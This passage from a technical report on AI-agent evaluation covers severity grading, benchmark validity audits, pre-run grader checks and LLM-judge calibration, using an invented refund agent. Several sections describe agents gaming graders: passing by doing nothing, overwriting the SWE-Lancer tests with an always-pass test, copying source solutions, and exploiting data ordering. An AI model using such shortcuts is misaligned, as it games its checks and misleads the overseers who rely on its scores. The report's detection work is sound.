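Taking the less severe grade produces few false alarms but misses more than a third of the critical failures. Taking the more severe grade misses only 4% of them but wrongly labels 19% of the other failures critical. In practice, the graders' mistakes usually overlap, so both effects will be smaller.

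Using the more severe grade suits a first pass before release, provided a person reviews the disputed cases. For estimating how common critical failures are, either rule biases the result, and adding a third grader is better. The company also has to use the same number of graders throughout. Lopez and colleagues' second clinician rated only 114 of the 259 suggestions, so those 114 had an extra chance of receiving a higher level.

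The record should keep the graders' original grades, whatever rule is used to resolve disagreements. If graders often differ by two levels on similar failures, the criteria are probably unclear and need another boundary case.

### Similar error rates with different severity

Two models can fail equally often and still differ in how much harm they do. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 21 open-weight models. The models answered 10,000 factual questions, and LLM judges rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (mostly invented) in half-point steps.

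Wang summarised each model's severe errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ *N*(*M* ≥ *m*) = *a* − *bm*.

*N* is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. If *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. If *b* is 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a larger share of the model's errors are severe.

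According to human ratings, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of *b*. According to the LLM judges' ratings, 31 pairs did. The LLM-based figure is better documented, because the paper describes the human rating procedure in detail for only 519 answers from 15 models.

Wang's main example is weaker than it looks because the slopes don't match the error counts. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, and their slopes (*b*) of 0.655 and 1.122 suggest that DeepSeek makes severe errors far more often. But Wang's table gives both models about 4,260 errors per million questions at severity 3 or above, and Ministral had more at 2.5 or above. The slopes can mislead because Wang fitted them from different starting points on the severity scale, which the full results list as 0.5 for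 DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral.

Simple counts still support the claim that models with similar error rates can differ in how often they make severe errors. Llama-3.1-8B had an error rate of 60.7% and Qwen3-Next-80B had one of 59.2%, but Llama made about 9,750 errors per million at severity 3 or above, while Qwen made about 3,250. Wang compared these counts directly, using the judges' ratings, and found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates.

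Several of the checks Wang planned in advance failed. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking of models by *b* correlated with the original at only 0.43, well below the target of 0.85. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16. Wang concludes that users must keep all nine levels, but the human rater in a pilot study could reliably distinguish only six. A ranking that depends on distinctions graders can't reliably make is a poor basis for choosing a model.

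The rule for combining two judges' ratings also mattered. Taking the higher rating left 27 distinguishable pairs, while taking the lower one left 58.

Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models, and most predictions were too low. An evaluator hoping to save on testing therefore can't infer how often critical failures will occur from a series of minor ones.

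The scale only partly measures consequences. An answer built around a wrong central claim scores 3, but one with a small invented detail scores 3.5, even if the wrong claim would do more harm. Wang also found that fabrication becomes more common as severity rises, but this is partly because the scale defines its top levels as fabrication.

### How human and model ratings differ

LLM judges often rate errors more harshly than people do. Wang had a person review 340 answers that the judges had scored 2, a moderate error. The reviewer found that 33.5% of them deserved 0 or 0.5. Typical cases were correct answers with many caveats, rounded numbers, and "emperor" where the reference answer had "king". Human raters made this kind of mistake 13.7% of the time.

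In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every one that a human expert had rated 2.5 or higher, but the published rates imply that there were only two. The judges also flagged nine others, so fewer than one in five of their severe ratings was right. Judges and humans still ranked 15 models by *b* in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. The judges therefore seem more useful for comparing models than for counting severe failures.

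People and models may also disagree about which kinds of error are worse. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students and four models to rate image descriptions, each with one deliberate mistake. The students marked down a wrong gender most, then a wrong colour, a wrong age and a wrong type of clothing. Three of the models treated colour errors as less serious than age errors. Only ByteDance's Doubao reproduced the students' order, and only when it was given a correct description instead of the image. It separated the types of error less clearly than the students did.

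The raters in that experiment judged overall quality without a rubric or stated consequences, so a scale like the refund agent's might reduce the disagreement. The students' order of severity also differed from that of an earlier human study, where colour errors were the worst. A company therefore can't assume that people share one sense of severity that a model only has to copy.

Some validation studies of severity scores don test whether the scores separate different levels of harm. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's 1-to-5 severity scores for mental-health conversations with the verdicts of two experts. The experts judged only whether each conversation was harmful, and the comparison counted every score from 2 to 5 as "harmful". Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the model could tell a 2 from a 5.

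### How a weighted score can hide a critical failure

Many evaluations turn severity levels into points and add them up. In this invented example, a company tests two versions of the refund agent in 200 conversations each, using a simpler three-level scale.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 10 | 8 |
| Major failures | 4 | 1 |
| Critical failures | 0 | 1 |
| Total with weights 1, 2 and 3 | 18 | 13 |
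| Average per conversation | 0.09 | 0.065 |

The average improves by more than a quarter, although the new version is the only one with a critical failure.

Larger weights can reverse the result. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a framework for assessing translations, uses default weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and severe errors, according to *Preliminary Stage*. With those weights, the old version scores 30 and the new one 38, so the new version looks worse. The European Parliament uses weights of 50, 150 and 1,500 for its translations, which makes one critical error equal to 30 minor ones. With any finite weights, removing enough minor failures will still make up for a critical one.

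The levels on a severity scale have an order, but nobody has measured the distances between them. Weighting the levels therefore requires a judgement about how many minor failures are as bad as one critical failure. The medical fine-tuning study avoids that judgement by using the most severe rating in a reply as the reply's overall risk, and separately counts how many kinds of risk are present.

Pakull and colleagues had a model write plain-language reports for cancer patients, with and without an expert-written example in the prompt. The example improved the automatic quality scores, but the number of reports with at least one critical error rose from 5 to 10 out of 25. In one case, the model recommended a drug that appeared only in the example and left out the clinical trial that the patient's doctors had recommended.

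A severity-weighted score with weights of 1, 2 and 3 showed no significant difference between the two prompts. The rise in critical errors was not statistically significant either, so the study doesn't prove that the example caused it. But a doctor who saw only the weighted scores would not have known that up to 40% of the reports contained an error that could harm a patient. Pakull and colleagues also applied a rule that one critical error made a report unacceptable for clinical use.

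The refund agent's record can do the same by listing the number of failures at each level and stating in advance that a version will be rejected if it has even one confirmed critical failure. A person should then confirm both the failure and its severity rating, because the version would also be rejected if a grader wrongly rated a serious failure as critical.

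## Checking the test and its grader before the run

A test can give wrong results even when its fault statement is precise and its oracle is suitable. This happened with several well-known agent benchmarks, and outsiders often found the mistakes only after companies had published scores. A few simple checks before the run can catch many of these mistakes.

### Two conditions for a valid result

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions. The first is task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the task should measure. The second is outcome validity: the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Together they require

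has the ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ receives a pass.

The test and its grader can each produce both kinds of error. This report counts it as a false positive when a capable agent can't finish because a website is down, or when the grader rejects finished work. It counts it as a false negative when an agent succeeds through a shortcut, or when the grader accepts unfinished work. Zhu and colleagues use the two terms the other way round. In a test for a single fault, the "ability" is the absence of that fault, so the refund agent should pass if and only if it doesn't announce nonexistent refunds.

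The paper turns these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 10 items on the task, 20 on the grader and 13 on how the builders report results. The task items include whether the agent can access the answers and whether anything left over from one task could affect the next. The grader items depend on the grading method. A phrase search must handle the word "not", and a comparison of database states must allow every state that a correct solution could produce. One reporting item is whether the builders published the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

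Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. A benchmark that scores well on part of the checklist can still be flawed. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark discussed earlier, got full marks on the ten task items, although the paper also uses it as an example of a benchmark that lacks task validity. The grader items revealed the problem, and an experiment measured it.

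### Graders that accepted bad work or rejected good work

Some τ-bench tasks ask for something the company's rules forbid, such as a change to a nonrefundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. For many of these tasks the grader checks nothing else, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested a do-nothing agent, which passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which output all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. These passes are false negatives, because neither agent looked up a ticket or explained a rule.

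OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer, had the opposite problem. Its graders find parts of a web page by their names and positions in the page's code. By the time of the audit, live websites had changed enough to break 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. The failures this caused are false positives, and Zhu and colleagues report that they lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of 46 is also 28%, this is the largest drop the broken tasks could cause, and a weaker agent would lose less.

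The third case concerns SWE-bench, which gives agents real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch, and the grader runs tests that the agent can't see. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in its two inputs. The test used only data in which both inputs had gaps in the same places. An agent's patch passed, even though the patched function stopped with an error whenever one input had more gaps than the other.

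Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for more wrong patches that a benchmark had passed. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran these on both the agents' patches and the project developers' reference patch, and reviewed the disagreements by hand. They also repaired the program that reads test results from the logs, which had sometimes read a comment as the name of a test. They found 169 such patches in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had screened for quality. The extra tests exposed 92 and the repaired log reader 79, with a small overlap.

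Correcting these false negatives changed 11 of the 45 rankings on the Verified leaderboard (24.4%) and 18 of 44 (40.9%) on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set. The corrections on Verified came from both the extra tests and the log reader, which accounted for nearly half of them.

### What audits found in 2026

SWE-bench's tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

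In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task did not ask for. In one case, the original developer had fixed three bugs in a single change, but the task described only one.

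These flaws produce false positives. The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems in OpenAI's audit, which did not cover the rest of the benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark.

The company's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Strict tests can therefore fail an agent that finds its own solution and pass one that reproduces the original from training.

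OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true share could be higher.

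In SWE-Bench Pro, overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions mostly led to false positives, while tests that covered too little led to false negatives by letting incomplete work through. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, which suggests that the agents were more likely to overlook false negatives. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, the models must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

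METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. It did not tell them where each patch came from. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate.

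False negatives make up only part of that gap. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the bug or for breaking other code, but rejected others for poor style, which the tests don't cover. Whether poor style counts as a failure depends on the requirement.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, from 27 problems, that the tests had rejected. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI had picked problems that its model kept failing, where bad tests are easiest to find. It also counted flawed problems, whereas METR counted only problems where the tests had rejected an actual valid patch. With only 27 problems, the 95% interval for METR's rate is about 1% to 18%.

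### Six checks before the run

An evaluator can look for these defects with six checks:

1. Give the grader a known good solution, which must pass.
2. Run a system that does nothing, which must fail.
3. Give the grader a plausible wrong answer, which must fail.
4. Give the grader a valid but unusual solution, which must pass.
5. Compare every requirement that the grader enforces with the task, and confirm that the task states it.
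6. Run a small pilot, and have a person read transcripts of both passes and failures.

Running the known good solution shows whether the task is possible and whether the grader works on the evaluator's own computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results for only the 484 of the 500 problems that Epoch has validated on its own infrastructure. Repeating this check before each run would have caught OSWorld's broken pages. The check can't reveal a test that is too strict, because developers usually write the tests around the known good solution. For example, the reference patch for the diagram tool did contain a function called `get_annotation`. The check also can't detect a grader that passes everything.

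Running a do-nothing agent exposes a grader that gives credit for inaction. An agent that outputs everything it can find is also worth trying, since it scored slightly higher than the do-nothing agent on τ-bench. When the correct action is to leave the database unchanged, the test should also require something an idle agent would not do, such as telling the customer why the airline refuses. A score of zero only shows that the grader rejects empty work. On BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, a do-nothing agent scored 0%, but about 12% of the reference queries in a sample of 500 were wrong.

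Plausible wrong answers test the grader closer to the boundary between pass and fail. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. An agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the LLM judge accepted it.

A numerical test can pass an incorrect program if its inputs vary too little. KernelBench checks programs for graphics processors by running them on random numbers. One of the functions it tests subtracts 2 from the input and replaces any negative result with zero. If all the random inputs are below 2, the correct output is always zero, so a program that ignores its input and returns zero will pass. The benchmark also never varied the size or memory layout of its inputs. After adding tests for such cases, Zhu and colleagues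 estimated that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

This check finds only the mistakes that somebody thinks to try. A language model can suggest more, which cost Yu and colleagues an average of $1.60 per task. A person still has to decide whether each new test is fair.

Running a valid but unusual solution through the grader is the most direct way to find out whether the grader is too strict. One BIRD task is to return details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, a reasonable query could return both or only one, but the grader accepts only results that match its reference. Someone who has read the task but not the grader or the reference answer is best placed to write the unusual solution, because they won't copy assumptions from either. A pass shows only that the grader accepts that one alternative.

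The evaluator can list each condition that the grader enforces beside the sentence in the task that states it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a task that omits a file path which the grader later assumes. Such a test measures whether the model guesses the path. Listing the conditions this way would have exposed both the unstated function name and the two extra bugs in OpenAI's examples. The evaluator can also check each requirement in the task against the grader to find any that it doesn't test.

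The comparison still requires some judgement, because a competent programmer can infer certain requirements from the surrounding code. OpenAI therefore gave its investigating agents access to each project's files. The comparison also can't show whether the requirement itself is right.

Reading transcripts can reveal problems nobody anticipated. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. In trial runs, agents always succeeded at one type of attack, which seemed suspicious. The agents were supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10%. For another attack, the grader looked for the command SLEEP in the database log without checking that the database had run it, which overstated performance by 32.5%.

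The reader needs transcripts that the grader passed as well as ones it failed, because an audit of failures alone, such as the one by Dong and colleagues, can't find bad work that the grader accepted. Readers also make mistakes. For example, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. A small sample can also miss rare errors. Even if a reader checks 30 passes and finds nothing wrong, the grader could still be wrong about almost 10% of all passes. Estimating that rate properly requires a calibration set.

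### Shortcuts and misleading scores

A transcript may show an agent doing something suspicious that had no effect on its score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, distinguish whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the score overstates the agent's ability as a result. If an agent opens a file of hidden answers but ignores it, its score is still valid. WildClawBench, however, gave full credit to an empty submission, so the score was misleading even though the agent had used no trick.

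They measure the effect as

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where the first score comes from a run with the shortcut and the second from the same task without it. In one test, the agent had to work out from data which variables caused which. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A program that considered only earlier variables as possible causes raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639, so *G* was 0.621. Its code looked ordinary, and a reader who didn't know how the data had been generated would probably have seen nothing wrong.

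Shao and colleagues also built HackDetect, which uses an LLM judge to search saved runs for all three steps. It flagged 331 of 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, mostly because the agents had found the source paper and copied its solution. On 53 human-labelled runs, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

The audit covered 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, but those from five benchmarks had already looked suspicious, so the results don't show how common shortcuts are in general. *G* could be calculated for only five cases and ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. These cases had known shortcuts, so the range doesn't describe a typical benchmark either.

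Before the run, an evaluator can check only whether a shortcut is available. The evaluator lists everything the agent can read, change or look up, and removes whatever gives away the answer or controls the grade. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent without the password could still replace the files inside with a test that always passes and score 100%.

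Other errors show up only after the run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran the graders of 97 professional tasks on the saved work of five models. For each model, two to nine recorded passes turned out to be failures, and one or two recorded failures turned out to be passes. The rerun graders always gave the same verdict on the same output, so a repeatability test would not have exposed the discrepancy. Saving the agent's outputs makes this kind of regrading possible.

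### The checks applied to the refund agent

The company can prepare most of its test cases by hand. The cases below are invented.

| Check | Ledger | What the agent does | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known good solution | Refund present | "I've refunded your order." | Pass |
| Known good solution | No refund | "I'm sorry, the refund did not go through." | Pass |
| Do-nothing system | No refund | Never replies | Should not count as good service |
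| Plausible wrong answer | No refund | "You should see the money shortly." | Fail |
| Plausible wrong answer | Refund added an hour after the message | "I've refunded your order." | Fail |
| Valid but unusual solution | No refund | "The bank turned us down twice, so nothing has left our account." | Pass |

The late refund tests whether the code reads the ledger as it stood when the message arrived. If the code reads the end-of-day ledger instead, this case will pass, which will expose the mistake.

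The do-nothing case reveals a weakness in the company's oracle. An agent that never replies passes every conversation because it never announces a false refund. Those passes are correct for this fault, but a manager could mistake a silent agent for a reliable one. The company can keep the oracle and report, next to the failure rate, how many customers received an answer about their refund.

For the fifth check, the rule against announcing nonexistent refunds has to appear in the instructions that the agent uses with real customers. If the company adds a reminder only for the test, the results won't reflect how the agent behaves with those customers.

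These prepared cases test only the grader. To find out whether the whole evaluation would detect a faulty agent, the company must plant a fault in the system itself. It should also repeat the six checks whenever it changes the judge, the payment software or the ledger format, because such changes can break a working grader, as happened with OSWorld when websites changed.

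## Measuring how often the oracle is wrong

Prepared test cases can show that an oracle makes a particular mistake, but not how often it makes mistakes on ordinary outputs. To estimate that, an evaluator measures the oracle's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set of outputs with trusted labels, and can then use these two measurements to correct the reported failure rate.

### Building a calibration set

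A calibration set needs outputs that the oracle passed as well as outputs it flagged, because all the failures it missed are among those it passed. Flagged outputs are usually scarcer, so it makes sense to label a larger share of them, but the evaluator then has to weight the results. In the earlier invented example, an oracle flagged 75 of 500 outputs, of which 30 were real failures, and missed another 20. Suppose a person labels all 75 flagged outputs and a random fifth of the 425 passed ones, and finds four failures among those 85. An unweighted count gives a catch rate of 30 out of 34, or 88%. But because only a fifth of the passed outputs were labeled, each of the four missed failures represents five, so the correct estimate is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

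The measured error rate also depends on how difficult the chosen outputs are. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a judge's precision under one type of prompt was 67% on a set of 81 hard cases and 96% in a representative sample. Hard cases help improve a judge, but they don't show how it performs in ordinary use.

The people who label the outputs should not see the oracle's verdicts, because they may defer to them. They do need the evidence required to decide each case, which for the refund agent includes the ledger. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a check in which one author relabelled a tenth of the judge's validation items blind. In six of the eight disagreements, the human was more lenient than the judge about what counted as a true detection. When disagreements mostly go one way, the judge and the labeller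 may be reading the criteria differently, although chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time.

At least two people should label part of the set independently, and the record should keep their original labels, as it does for severity grades. Labelling mistakes distort the results more when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a real failure, and a labeller finds all 20 but also marks 2% of the clean conversations as faulty. About 40 conversations are then labelled faulty, and a perfect oracle would appear to miss half of them.

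*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this if the labellers' error rates are known. The method assumes that, for a given true answer, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. That is doubtful for ambiguous messages, which both may misread.

The oracle can disagree with a label without being wrong. The reviewers' guide in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) sorts apparent false positives into false alarms, labelling mistakes, and correct detections of some other error. In the last case, a judge might flag a refund conversation because the agent stated the wrong amount, which is a different fault with its own record. Reviewers should also recheck some of the agreements, because label corrections limited to disagreements can only make the oracle look more accurate.

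### Why high agreement can hide missed failures

Many evaluations report how often the oracle agrees with human labels. If 2% of conversations contain a failure, an oracle that passes every conversation will agree with the labels 98% of the time but miss every failure.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme example from Meta. Two judges graded 1,000 outputs, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge B agreed with the labels on 90% of the outputs and Judge A on 85%, but B missed 36 of the 83 violations and A missed 20. B agreed more often because it raised fewer false alarms, 69 against A's 133.

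Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, the difference between their flagged rates is *J* times the difference between their true failure rates. *J* is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B, so A preserves more of any real difference.

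However, A's extra false alarms also add noise. At this failure rate the two effects almost cancel, and A needs only about 2% fewer outputs than B to detect the same change. *J* is a better guide than agreement, but reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, with the counts used to calculate them, is safer.

### What flagged outputs alone can show

Checking only the flagged outputs takes less work and still measures precision. In *RAG-TESTER*, Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering a question. Their LLM judge flagged 41,926 failures. They checked a sample of 382 and classed 74 as false alarms, which gives a precision of 80.6%.

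Nobody checked the roughly 102,000 outputs the judge passed, so its sensitivity is unknown. The judge caught about 97% of all failures if 1% of those outputs were real failures, but about 62% if 20% were, and the precision figure would be the same in both cases.

The precision figure is uncertain because the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of four larger language models. A person reviewed only the six cases that the vote didn't settle. The sample also combined tests generated in two different ways. Maiztegui and colleagues report that their method found 6.6% more failures than a simpler one, but the difference would disappear if their method's flags were about five percentage points less precise.

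In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) measured both false positives and false negatives. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, uses an LLM judge for 109 criteria, such as whether one labelled date drives the whole timeline. For each criterion, they prepared a clean spreadsheet and one with a deliberate violation, and the judge graded each spreadsheet three times. The judge wrongly flagged a clean spreadsheet in 1 of 327 gradings (0.3%) and missed the violation in 11 of 327 (3.4%).

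The judge did worse on real work, a set of 12 spreadsheets built by agents and graded by experts. Across 1,152 verdicts, it wrongly flagged 1.8% of the satisfied criteria and missed 11.1% of the violations. The prepared violations were deliberately unambiguous, which probably explains much of the gap. Paired examples are still a good way to find criteria that the judge can't apply, but one faulty spreadsheet per criterion is too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity on that criterion.

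Poeltl and colleagues also used the measured false-positive rate to set their verdict rule. The rule allows a spreadsheet a few flagged violations, enough that a perfect one would pass about 95% of the time. They acknowledge that some spreadsheets with real violations also pass, so the reported pass rates are upper bounds.

### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose the company has not yet connected its evaluation to the payment ledger and relies on an LLM judge that has to infer from the transcript alone whether a refund exists. To build a calibration set, staff compare old conversations with the ledger by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and select 50 faulty and 150 clean ones. The judge flags 40 of the faulty conversations and 6 of the clean ones, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 96%. It then flags 68 of 1,000 test conversations (all of these numbers are invented).

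The flagged rate of 6.8% includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *f* the flagged rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The judge flags a share *Se* of the failures and a share 1 − *Sp* of the clean conversations, so

*f* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*).

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*f* = *p* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*),

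and solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their sensitivity and specificity are swapped relative to those in this report.

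For the refund agent, the corrected rate is

(0.068 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.76 ≈ 3.7%.

That is about 37 failures in the 1,000 conversations.

| | Real failure | Clean conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | About 30 | About 38 |
| **Judge passes it** | About 7 | About 925 |

Fewer than half of the 68 flags mark real failures, compared with 40 of the 46 in the calibration set, where failures are much more common. The company therefore can't use the calibration set's precision as an estimate of precision on the test.

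### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds uncertainty. With *n* test conversations, *m*₀ clean calibration items and *m*₁ faulty ones, its approximate standard error is

√[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

For the refund agent this is 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8% to 8.2%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the company should report an interval from 0% to about 8%. Lee and colleagues adjust the calculation for small samples, which gives an upper limit of 7.9%.

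About 78% of the variance in the corrected failure rate comes from the specificity, 21% from the test conversations and 1% from the sensitivity. The specificity matters most because nearly all the conversations are clean, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects almost every one. Six false alarms in 150 clean items are compatible with a specificity from about 92% to 98%. At 92%, the judge would flag about 80 of 1,000 conversations even if the agent never failed, which is more than the 68 it did flag. At 98%, the corrected failure rate would be about 6%.

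If the company tolerates a 2% failure rate, it cannot tell whether the agent is within that tolerance. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. The test calculates how often the judge would flag an agent that failed exactly 2% of the time, which is 0.04 + 0.76 × 0.02 = 5.5%, and then allows for the uncertainty in all the estimates. At the 5% significance level, the company would need fewer than 27 flags in 1,000 to show that the agent is within tolerance. By the same calculation, it would need at least 84 to show that the agent exceeds it.

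An agent that never failed would still draw about 40 flags, so it would almost certainly not pass the test with this calibration set. The company could find this out before the run, because the limit of 27 flags depends only on the tolerance, the calibration results and the planned number of conversations.

Judging 100,000 test conversations instead of 1,000 would shrink the margin only from ±4.5 points to ±4.0. At the same rates, 10,000 test conversations and 1,200 clean calibration items would give an interval from just over 2% to 5.3%, barely enough to show that the agent exceeds the tolerance.

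### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the test conversations as on the calibration set. The share of faulty items may differ between the two sets, as it does for the refund agent. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this difference causes no bias as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

That condition can fail when the company changes the model behind its agent. Suppose a new version also fails 3.7% of the time but writes in a more confident style, and the judge's specificity drops from 96% to 94%. The judge will flag about 8.7% of its conversations. If the company reuses the old calibration results, it will calculate a failure rate of 6.2% and may reject a version that is no worse.

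*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how severe this can be. It compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, where Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. One judge had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with shared calibration results increased the false gap to 33 points. The interval, from 19 to 49 points, excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion still looked statistically convincing.

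Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. A significant difference is a useful warning sign, but the absence of one doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, the judge's *J* did not differ significantly between the models, and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

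Error rates can also differ between groups of conversations within one evaluation. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, a judge agreed with the reference labels on 92.4% of 288 items, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the type of prompt. The reference labels came from another language model, so some of these differences may come from that model's mistakes. For the refund agent, the company should at least check whether the judge does equally well on timeouts and on ordinary requests.

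A calibration set can also understate a judge's miss rate if its failures are easier to spot than those in the test. Poeltl and colleagues' judge missed 3.4% of violations in prepared spreadsheets but 11.1% in agents' real work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so they do not generally carry over from one agent to another. It proposes that evaluators who lack calibration data for a new agent report a range of possible results instead of one corrected number. The paper does not test the full procedure on real evaluations with live judges.

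The correction is also unstable when a judge is close to guessing, because the formula divides by *J*. If *J* is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the failure rate. Calculation can't recover information missing from the judge's verdicts, so the company would do better to improve the judge or use people. A negative corrected rate means the judge flagged less often than its measured false-alarm rate predicts, which doesn't prove that the agent never fails.

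### Alternatives to the Rogan-Gladen correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects for the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the test conversations, and the evaluator subtracts the true rate in that sample from the judge's flagged rate in the same sample. The evaluator then subtracts this difference from the judge's flagged rate in the other conversations. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and weights the judge's verdicts according to their accuracy.

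The sample has to be random. In the refund agent's calibration set, the judge flagged 23% of the conversations and 25% were faulty, so PPI would raise the test's flagged rate by two points, to 8.8%. This is far too high, because the judge's misses outnumber its false alarms in the calibration set but not in the test.

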